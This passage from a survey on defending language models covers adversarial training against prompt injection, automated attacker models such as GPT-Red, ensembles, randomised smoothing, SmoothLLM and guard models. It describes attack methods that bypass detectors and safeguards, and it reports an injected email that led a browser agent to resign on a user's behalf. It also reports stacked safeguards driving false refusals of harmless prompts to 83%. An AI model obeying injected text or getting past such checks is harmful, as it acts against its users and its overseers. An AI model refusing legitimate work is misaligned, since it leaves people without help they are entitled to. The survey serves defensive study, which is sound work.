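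StruQ trains for this with ordinary supervised learning. Its designers inserted instructions into the data part of a prompt and trained the model to give the answer it would have given without them:

$$L = -\log p_\theta(y_{\text{clean}} \mid s,\, d')$$

Here *s* is the trusted instruction and *d*′ is the contaminated data. Reserved markers separate the two, and a filter strips those markers from incoming data so that an attacker can't forge them.

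SecAlign, from 2024, also shows the model the wrong answer. Each training example has a response *y*⁺ that serves the user and a response *y*⁻ that obeys the injection, and the loss compares them:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid s,d')}{p_0(y^+\mid s,d')} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid s,d')}{p_0(y^-\mid s,d')}\right)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *p*₀ is the model before training. The loss falls as training makes the good response more likely and the bad response less likely relative to *p*₀. The parameter β sets how sensitive the loss is to these changes. Meta SecAlign applies this method to Meta's Llama models.

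He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that all three methods rely on injections that people wrote by hand or from templates. Attacks from fixed lists of similar injections have success rates close to zero against models trained this way, but adaptive attackers succeed much more often against both StruQ and Meta SecAlign.

### Attacker models in the training loop

Laboratories now train a second language model to generate attacks for adversarial training. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this process for a browser agent, which clicks and types on the user's behalf. The attacker drafts a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns everything the agent would think and do in response. The attacker revises the draft several times before choosing a final version, and reinforcement learning makes successful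 approaches more likely. OpenAI then retrains the agent, prioritizing the attacks that currently succeed against it, and also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

One attack from this loop was an email that told the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. An outside attacker would have had a harder time finding such a message because OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning. Despite this advantage over outside attackers, OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

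Google DeepMind described a similar approach in 2025, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. The company continuously runs a suite of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini, and uses the results to make the next version harder to manipulate.

The largest published effort is GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI built from GPT-5.5 and used in training GPT-5.6, its mid-2026 model. Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker by self-play, in which it and the defenders improve together. A round begins with a task from ordinary training, such as searching a mailbox or repairing code. The program pauses the defender just before it reads outside material and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak a private key. The attacker may change only a designated part of that material, such as one email or search result. It can test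 drafts on the defender and see the response, sometimes including the probability of each token.

Automatic checks then reject attacks that break the rules. If the final version passes, the defender resumes work with the altered item in place. Reinforcement learning updates both the attacker and the defender. The attacker is rewarded if the defender carries out the malicious goal, and the defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the original task.

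Early runs used a single defender, and the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Adding many defenders with different strengths forced it to look for weaknesses in each. The final run used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. The trained attacker, GPT-Red, found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios on a replica of a public prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026).

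### How much GPT-5.6 gained

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each type of task, and all tasks in which an agent works on software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out group, and 89% in the group where it did best. Attacks in which the injected text imitates the model's reasoning succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but only 4.1% of the time against GPT-5.6.

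GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the public competition. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people wrote those attacks against other models and did not adapt them to this one.

GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the chat, succeeded only 0.05% of the time against Sol, the flagship version of GPT-5.6. For its attacks hidden in tools and outside content, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates of 3.77% against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, the smallest version. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 3.77% chance each time would succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 54% of the time.

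Resistance to jailbreaks did not improve in the same way. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), scores on a test with known injections in search results and function calls rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for Sol. But in the card's jailbreak test, where a simulated attacker adapts over a long conversation, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the versions released that August, also describes jailbreak resistance as comparable to that of recent models. This is probably because GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. R2D2, on a far smaller scale, also improved most against the attacks used in training.

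Separately, before the preview, OpenAI used over 700,000 A100-equivalent chip-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. This search tested the safeguards, though OpenAI also fixes the weaknesses such tests expose and then tests again.

A model can look robust just because it refuses more requests or does less. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests, but it gave no figures with this claim. OpenAI also ran all these robustness tests itself, mostly with its own attacker. The size of GPT-5.6's gain is therefore provisional, since R2D2 also looked strong until outsiders designed an attack for it.

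### Stronger attackers and better training data

An attacker that succeeds more often doesn't necessarily provide better training data. He et al. compared two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. But after the model was trained by reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded on 47.5% of test tasks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's data also gave worse results in two of the other three comparisons, but by only one or two tasks out of 40.

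He and colleagues attribute this to repetition. An attacker that finds one working trick can keep collecting rewards by rewording it for each new task, so thousands of its attacks may teach the defender to resist only that trick. Both attackers had incentives for variety, but these measured differences in wording, which an attacker can create by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

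Training on these attacks also made the models worse at their jobs. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training. After supervised training on injected examples it completed only 15% or 16%, depending on the attacker, and after reinforcement learning between 26% and 30%. The reinforcement learning used a single score for a whole task:

$$r = \Phi_{\text{user}}\,(1-\Phi_{\text{attack}})$$

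Each Φ is 1 if the agent completed the corresponding task and 0 otherwise. An agent that ignores the injection but gives up halfway scores 0, the same as one that obeys the attacker, so the score doesn't show which step went wrong.

Their own method, PIPETTE, changes both halves of the loop. On the attacking side, a language model describes how each successful injection works, and an algorithm breaks these descriptions down into a small dictionary of strategies. The attacker earns a bonus for successes that the dictionary can't explain. On the defending side, PIPETTE scores individual tokens. It computes how likely the model would be to write each token *y*ⱼ if someone had pointed out the injection and told it to ignore it (*z*⁺), and how likely if told to obey it (*z*⁻):

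$$r(y_j) = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_j \mid H, z^+, y_{<j})}{p_\theta(y_j \mid H, z^-, y_{<j})}$$

*H* is everything the agent has read so far, including the injection, and *y*<ⱼ is what it has already written in this step. A positive value marks a token that belongs to the user's task, and a negative value marks one that serves the attacker. The model receives these hints only during training.

He and colleagues then attacked the trained models with a search that made up to 248 attempts per task and improved its injections after each failure.

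| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Ordinary tasks completed before | Ordinary tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 2.5% | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |

The gains are large and come without the usual loss of ability on clean tasks. Under attack, however, Qwen3.6-27B completed fewer of the users' tasks, 90% instead of 97.5%. The test was fairly gentle. It covered 40 pairs of user and attacker tasks, and the attacking model was small and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE. PIPETTE's designers also ran the test themselves, so the defence has not yet been tested against the kind of outside attack that defeated R2D2.

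### Model size and the cost of attack and defence

Larger language models don't reliably resist attacks better than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, although robustness differed greatly between families. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a comparison of seven models, also found that size did not predict robustness, and that the models' ranking depended on how success was measured.

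Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied the question over a much wider range of model sizes, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights. They turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, which makes it easy to tell whether an attack has worked. Before adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time, but on spam a model with 6.7 billion weights did worse than one with 124 million.

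They then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round, they added 200 new attacks on the current model to a pool and trained on a mixture of attacked and clean examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it under 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean data usually held steady or improved, unlike in image classifiers. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but more computation in total, because each round uses more computation on a large model.

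To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation *A* an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent *D* on adversarial training. The results roughly follow a power law:

$$A \propto D^{\,s}$$

Howe and colleagues found that *s* was below 1 for every model size they studied, so when a defender doubles their compute, the attacker can keep up by less than doubling theirs. If *s* were 0.5, a defender would need four times as much compute to double what the attacker needs. Larger models start from a better position, however, and each increase in size raised the compute needed for attack relative to that needed for defence. If this continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. That is a long extrapolation from classifiers and one training method, and Howe and colleagues note that more efficient methods,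 such as latent adversarial training, could shift the balance towards the defender.

More computation doesn't help if the attack differs too much from those used in training. Howe and colleagues trained models on adversarial strings at the end of the prompt, then tested them with the strings in other positions. When the string sat nine-tenths of the way through the prompt, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones lost much of it. When it came at the very start, no model of any size resisted reliably.

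## Ensembles: averaging, voting and random perturbation

Adversarial training leaves a model exposed to attacks unlike those it was trained on. A developer may therefore combine several models, hoping that an attack will have to fool all of them at once. This helps only to the extent that the models fail on different inputs.

Suppose two detectors each miss a share *p* of attacks, and the system blocks whatever either of them flags. An attack gets through only if both miss it, and the probability of that is

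$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if a miss by one detector doesn't change the odds of a miss by the other, and 1 if they miss exactly the same attacks. At *p* = 0.1, the pair misses 1% of attacks when *r* = 0, 5.5% when *r* = 0.5 and 10% when *r* = 1. The second detector is still worth having at *r* = 0.5, because it catches 45% of what the first one misses. But a developer who assumed independence would underestimate the misses more than fivefold.

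Security guides often recommend stacking safeguards because their mistakes are likely to be uncorrelated. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that people have inferred this from how different the mechanisms look, without measuring it.

Language models make many of the same mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

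### How transferred attacks raise the correlation

Attacks often transfer from one model to another, and when they do, both models fail on the same input. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues measured this on ImageNet in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). The network Inception v3 misclassified 22% of unaltered photographs and 43.8% of photographs altered to fool a different network, Inception v4.

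Different detectors can also miss the same attacks. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked three detectors of adversarial images one at a time, then tried each set of attacks on the other two. One detector, by Gong and colleagues, is a network trained on attacked images, while another, by Feinman and colleagues, applies a statistical test to the classifier's last hidden layer. Despite this difference, 96% of the images that got past Gong's detector also got past Feinman's, though only 21% of those that got past Feinman's also got past Gong's. Among language models, Maloyan (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that attacks transferred between open models up to 62.6% of the time.

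These shared failures arose without anyone looking for them, but an adaptive attacker searches for them, for example by optimizing an input against the sum of all the members' losses. Members' failures can therefore be much more correlated under such an attack than on a fixed set of old attacks. The attacker can also keep trying, and would soon succeed even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of beating both detectors.

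### Rules for combining the members

The usual rules are to reject an input if any member flags it, to take a majority vote, or to compare the members' average score with a threshold. The table covers three hypothetical, independent detectors, each of which misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs.

| Rule | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 1% |
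| Any member can veto | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 0.03% |

The veto misses a hundredth as many attacks as a single detector but triples the false alarms. The majority vote improves both figures, though it catches fewer attacks than the veto. These results assume that the detectors' errors are independent. Three detectors with identical errors would perform like one under any of these rules. Under a veto, though, false alarms rise less when the detectors wrongly flag the same harmless inputs.

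Averaging takes account of how confident each member is. If three detectors give scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, a majority vote with a threshold of 0.5 lets the input through, while the average of 0.57 blocks it. An attacker can exploit this by concentrating on the weakest member. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 average 0.43, so the input passes even though two detectors flagged it.

The threshold for the combined score also needs its own tuning. *GuardNet* (2026) describes an ensemble of small jailbreak detectors whose F1 score rose from about 0.77 to 0.92 when the threshold increased from 0.5 to 0.65. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

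A quorum rule flags an input only if a set number of members agree. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) applies one to detectors of prompt injection that each read a different layer of the same language model, and derives a limit on the ensemble's false positive rate:

$$Q \le \exp\!\left(-2L\left(\frac{\Gamma}{L}-\beta\right)^{2}\right)$$

*L* is the number of detectors, Γ is the quorum and β is the highest false positive rate of any one detector. With 20 detectors, a quorum of 10 and β = 5%, the limit is 0.03%. The derivation treats the detectors as independent, but each layer of a network computes its values from the layer before. If all 20 detectors made the same mistakes, the false positive rate would stay at 5%.

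### Members designed to differ

Developers try to lower the correlation by making the members dissimilar. *ATHENA* (2020) trains each member on images altered in a different way and combines their predictions, for instance by majority vote. It uses many alterations because its designers found that the most effective one depended on the attack, and that it was hard to find two or three that worked against every attack. A developer can also pair detectors that take different inputs, such as a classifier of the model's text and an activation probe (a small classifier of the model's internal activations).

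Warren He and colleagues tested three ensemble defences for images against an attacker who knew how they worked. One of them, feature squeezing by Xu and colleagues, runs one classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a blurred copy, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. The two alterations seem to complement each other, because reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels and blurring removes large changes to a few. The detector had scored 99.74% against attackers unaware of it, but He and colleagues beat it on every image they tried. On handwritten digits, they needed changes 23% larger than those that beat the colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, smaller changes were enough.

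The next defence combined a general classifier with specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits, so that an attack would have to fool all the relevant members in the same way. The attack succeeded every time, with changes about 81% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network.

The last was an any-member veto by the three detectors from the transfer experiment. The attackers treated "flagged by any detector" as an extra label and searched for images that avoided it. The changes they needed grew by 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18, but people still couldn't see them. (These figures are Euclidean lengths: the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.)

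Combining defences made most of these attacks harder, but not nearly enough to stop the attacker. Each experiment used at most 100 images, enough to show that the defences fail but too few to measure small differences between them.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Ensemble adversarial training uses several models in training but deploys only one, so it adds no computation when answering a request. Tramèr and colleagues designed it to prevent the gradient masking that single-step adversarial training can cause. For each batch of images, the training program uses attacks computed on either the network being trained or one of several other networks whose weights are fixed. The network being trained can't weaken the attacks computed on those fixed networks.

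Tramèr and colleagues tested the result with 20 attacks computed on networks not used in training. The strongest raised an ordinary ImageNet network's error rate to 44.4%. The rate was 34.5% after single-step adversarial training and 27.0% after ensemble adversarial training. The ensemble-trained network misclassified 20.2% of unaltered images, so the transferred attacks added less than 7 percentage points.

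The networks did about as badly as those with ordinary single-step training when attackers had access to the weights and used either multi-step attacks or single-step attacks that begin with a small random move.

One of the networks came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with 95.3% accuracy under attacks submitted by other contestants. In the final round, the winning defence also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% on some attacks. The highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, came from a contestant who randomly altered each image before passing it to Tramèr and colleagues' network.

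### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Random alterations can also support a proof. In randomised smoothing, the ensemble consists of many runs of one network *f* on noisy copies of the same image. The smoothed classifier *g* returns the label that *f* gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here η is Gaussian noise added to every pixel value, and σ is its standard deviation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with a Euclidean length below *R* can change the answer, where

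$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Under noise, the most common label has a probability of at least *p*A, and every other label has at most *p*B. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so *R* = (0.5 / 2) × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64. An attacker limited to a perturbation of that length could change one pixel value by about 163 steps out of 255, or 100 values by about 16 steps each.

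The proof considers the worst network that is consistent with the observed votes. Suppose there are two labels and the network answers "cat" for 90% of noisy copies. When an attacker shifts the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The network that loses the most "cat" votes is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For a shift of length *d*, even that network still answers "cat" with probability

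$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

With σ = 0.5, this is about 75% at *d* = 0.3 and reaches 50% at *d* = 0.64, where the majority could change.

The theorem holds for any network and any search method the attacker uses. It also avoids the problem of correlated members. The attacker must choose an image before the program draws the noise, and the draws are independent, so he can't coordinate the votes.

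The certificate takes a lot of computation because nobody can calculate *p*A exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Prediction without a certificate needs only about 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the program abstains when the vote is too close, as it did for 12% of images. An attacker can force abstentions by altering an image so that the vote is nearly even.

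Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, and the same classifier labelled 67% correctly without an attack. At a radius of 3.0, these figures fell to 12% and 44%, because larger radii require more noise, which also obscures the image.

A certificate covers one image and guarantees only that changes shorter than *R* won't alter its label, which may already be wrong. Rotating the picture can easily produce a change longer than *R*, and so can small changes to every pixel. An attacker who moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps, the usual limit in tests of adversarial training, makes a change of length 1.74, far beyond the example's radius of 0.64. Since the program estimates *p*A from a sample, each certificate in these experiments also had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

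### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), a later image defence, seemed to offer robustness with a fraction of the computation, though without a proof. It combines predictions within one network. The network receives several copies of an image at different resolutions, each with random noise, and small classifiers attached to its intermediate layers each make a prediction. A rule called CrossMax adjusts these predictions to a common scale and gives each class its third-highest score, so that high scores from only one or two layers can't decide the result.

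Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. They also reported that attacks on the network produced changes a person could recognise, such as cat-like features in an attack aimed at the label "cat". Attacks on robust networks often produce such changes.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the network from the released code and measured its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The noise and the CrossMax rule were masking the gradients, so the researchers computed their attacks on a version that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then transferred them to the real network. They also averaged the gradient over many random draws, used more steps and changed the loss function. Robust accuracy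 fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

None of these techniques was new. Some of the changes the attack made were still recognisable to people, so recognisable changes are poor evidence of robustness. A bug in the first version of the evaluation allowed changes up to ten times larger than the limit. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. They are based on 100 test images and on networks that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves, which are smaller than some in the original paper.

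### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies randomized smoothing to prompts by changing random characters instead of adding Gaussian noise. The method relies on the paper's finding that suffixes produced by GCG usually stop working if a few of their characters change. It makes *N* copies of the prompt, randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each, and has the model answer every copy. A separate check then classifies each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the system returns one of the answers with the majority classification.

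The certificate assumes that the attack is "*k*-unstable", which means that it fails if and only if at least *k* characters of the suffix change. From *k*, the lengths of the prompt and suffix, and the percentage of altered characters, Robey and colleagues calculate α, the probability that one altered copy defeats the attack. The probability that the vote defeats it is then

$$P(\text{defended}) = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

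With ten copies, the vote has a 99.4% chance of defeating the attack when α = 0.8, but only a 3.3% chance when α = 0.2. The vote amplifies whatever most copies do, so it protects the system only if most copies break the attack.

Because SmoothLLM's certificate holds only for attacks that are fragile in the assumed way, it is weaker than Cohen and colleagues' certificate for images, which holds for any attack within the radius. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) explain why SmoothLLM's certificate doesn't cover fluent jailbreaks. A request disguised as role-play has no suffix, and its meaning survives a few misspelt words, so α is close to zero. In tests on six open-weight models, they found a case in which character changes raised the attack success rate.

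*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces the strict assumption with a probabilistic one based on measured attack success. The new assumption is more realistic for suffix attacks, but it needs checking for each type of attack and model, and it doesn't yet cover changes that preserve a prompt's meaning.

SmoothLLM worked well against the attacks it was designed to stop. Robey and colleagues reduced GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, an open chat model, and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. Using just two copies of the prompt, each with 10% of its characters swapped, reduced the rates to 13.9% and 3.1%. SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request in ordinary prose, on Vicuna and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues also tested an adaptive version of GCG, which did no better than the original, but it still searched for suffixes that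 small character changes can break.

The method requires *N* times as many model runs and makes the answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters altered, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues largely avoided this loss in a variant that uses the altered copies only for the vote and then answers the original prompt. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) addresses the same loss by paraphrasing or summarising the prompt instead of altering characters.

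Alotaibi and Ahmed later tested a similar defence with four copies of each prompt. On Vicuna, it cut the success rate of a fixed suffix from 32% to 5%. An adaptive search that wrote fluent prompts succeeded 74% of the time without the defence and 65% with it. On Llama 2, prompts optimised against the defence succeeded 42% of the time without it and 53% with it. This difference could be chance, but the voting rule can do harm. If the altered copies make the model less likely to refuse, the majority of responses comply, and the system returns a harmful answer that the original prompt might not have produced.

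### Committees and stacks around language models

Voting can help more when the members are different models. Maloyan studied models that grade other models' answers. An attacker can manipulate these graders by hiding instructions in an answer. Attacks succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, but 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models that decided by majority vote.

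The usual justification for such committees is Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority vote becomes more reliable as members are added, provided they err independently and each is right more than half the time. Maloyan notes that Gemma-3-4B doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, and attributes the gain to the variety of models on the committee. An attacker who optimised against the whole committee would probably succeed more than 19.3% of the time, because attacks often transfer between open models.

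Alotaibi and Ahmed made the most direct test of stacking. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna and gave a veto to each one that could block. The safeguards included the perturb-and-vote defence, a guard model, two activation probes, a filter for improbable text and a system prompt that encourages refusal. They attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests and recorded which requests got through. Excluding the guard model, the results for each pair of safeguards had a correlation between 0.49 and 0.65.

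These figures are weak evidence of shared flaws, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Even two runs of the same attack against Vicuna with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. Adjusting for differences in difficulty between requests removed 71% of the association between safeguards.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the assembled stack. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards let through 57% of attacks. That was better than the 65% for the best of the six alone, but worse than the 47% a developer would have predicted from the requests that beat every safeguard separately. None of the four pairs they tested outperformed its stronger member. (McKenzie and colleagues have also broken a safeguard pipeline by defeating its stages in sequence.)

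False refusals rose much more, from 8% with Vicuna alone to 83% with the full stack, on harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. At least one of the seven safeguards refused 60% of these prompts when used alone. The stack refused another 23% because some safeguards changed the prompt or the model's behaviour in ways that triggered more refusals. The rate in service would be lower because ordinary traffic contains fewer borderline prompts.

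The guard model provided nearly all the protection, but its effectiveness depended on the attack. The genetic search in the table, which recombines stock sentences, tried about 720 prompts per request. The other attack, which uses a language model to rewrite the request, tried about 24.

| Safeguard around Vicuna | Attack success, genetic search | Attack success, language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|
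| None | 74% | 22% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Activation probe, middle layer | 73% | 21% |
| Perturb and vote | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The genetic search left signs of a jailbreak in its prompts, and the guard model recognised them. The language model made the requests themselves look harmless, and it got past the guard model six times as often with a thirtieth of the attempts. Vicuna and Llama 2 are small, old models, so these percentages don't carry over to current systems. But a developer who tested only with the genetic search would have concluded that the guard model stopped almost everything.

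## Guard models that classify prompts and responses

A guard model classifies the prompts sent to the primary model and the responses it produces. It does not change the primary model, so a developer can add a guard model to almost any system, including one built on another company's model. Most guard models are language models retrained to classify text instead of answering it.

### From a written policy to a trained classifier

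Building a guard model starts with a written policy that defines what counts as harmful. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the process in detail for a family of guard models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its policy lists eight kinds of harmful content: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts such as hate speech, political falsehoods and copyright violations. Jailbreaks form a ninth category that applies only to prompts, because the harm in a response depends on its content, not on how the user obtained it.

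The team then assembled 1.19 million labelled examples, about 41% prompts and 59% responses. People labelled some of them, and language models generated much of the rest. To keep the classifier from treating a word like "make" as suspicious, the team paired dangerous requests with harmless ones of the same form, such as a question about making a cake. Chat models rarely write harmful responses, so the team got those from base models, which have not been trained to behave as assistants.

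Several larger Qwen models voted on the labels of unlabelled examples. On a hand-labelled set, the votes reached an F1 score above 0.9, where

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision *P* is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall *R* is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The guard model probably inherits some of the mistakes that the larger models share. A translation model translated the examples into 15 more languages.

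The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The input contains the policy, the conversation and the required output format, and the model learns to write the correct label. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also start from written rules and synthetic examples.

Some developers instead fine-tune an encoder, which processes a whole text at once and outputs a classification without generating text. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes an encoder with 0.3 billion weights and compares it with guard models that have 7 to 27 billion. The encoder separately predicts the type of harm and the jailbreak strategy, among other things, and fixed rules combine these predictions into a verdict.

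### Scores and thresholds

A guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" also provides a score. Just before it writes the verdict, it assigns a number, called a logit, to each possible token. If ℓᵤ is the logit for "unsafe" and ℓₛ the logit for "safe", the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{e^{\ell_u}}{e^{\ell_u}+e^{\ell_s}}$$

and the system blocks the input when *s*(*x*) is at least τ, the threshold. Equal logits give a score of 0.5, and a lead of 1 for "unsafe" gives 0.73.

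Suppose that this lead averages −3 on harmless inputs and +1 on harmful ones, and that in both groups it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The developer can then choose among these results:

| Threshold τ | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.50 | 31% | 6.7% |
| 0.73 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 0.95 | 84% | 0.13% |

Only a model that separates the two groups better can reduce both errors at once. A busy service with mostly harmless traffic needs a false positive rate about as low as the one in the last row, and at that setting this hypothetical guard model would miss most attacks.

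If scores were true probabilities, the best threshold would follow from the cost of each error. Blocking is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss, *s* × *C*ₘ, exceeds that of a false alarm, (1 − *s*) × *C*f, which gives

$$\tau = \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

A developer who considers a missed attack 99 times as bad as a false alarm would block everything that scores 0.01 or higher. But scores depend on the training data. The Qwen Team found that doubling the share of safe examples made its model more permissive in borderline cases. Developers are therefore better off choosing a threshold by measuring both error rates on traffic like their own.

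Qwen3Guard offers a coarse version of this choice. It labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the developer decides whether to block controversial text (strict mode) or let it through (loose mode). To find controversial examples for training, the team trained one stricter and one more lenient model and looked for examples that the two models labeled differently.

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested both modes on texts of about 250 words. Strict mode missed 12% of the harmful texts and flagged 15% of the harmless ones, while loose mode missed 44% and flagged 4%. Which mode scores better depends on the benchmark, because benchmarks follow different policies. On the Aegis test set, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 score of 91.4 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation test set, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

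### Guard models with a fixed list of harms

*HaloGuard 1.0* (Kaushik, 2026) credits Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, with establishing the pattern for open guard models. Llama Guard classifies prompts and responses against a fixed list of risks. Google's ShieldGemma does much the same. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, adds adversarial prompts to the training data and also detects whether a response is a refusal. Qwen3Guard also detects refusals and supports 119 languages and dialects.

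The Qwen Team compared these models on seven English benchmarks for prompts and seven for responses. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Guard model | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion weights) | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 75.9 | 67.5 |
| ShieldGemma (27 billion) | 70.0 | 65.9 |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| PolyGuard (7 billion) | 87.0 | 74.0 |
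| Qwen3Guard (8 billion), strict mode | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion), loose mode | 86.3 | 82.4 |

Qwen3Guard's reported average on prompts is higher, at 90.0, because it uses the score from whichever mode did better on each benchmark. A developer has to choose a mode without knowing the correct labels. With either mode fixed, Qwen3Guard's average is about the same as WildGuard's and slightly below that of PolyGuard, another open guard model. On responses, Qwen3Guard leads in both modes.

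Some of the benchmarks are also easy. SimpleSafetyTests contains only plainly harmful prompts, so a guard model that flagged everything would score 100. Llama Guard 3 scores 99.5 on it, but only 53.8 on ToxicChat, which consists of real users' messages to a chatbot. A guard model can therefore have a high average score and still do poorly on the benchmark closest to ordinary use.

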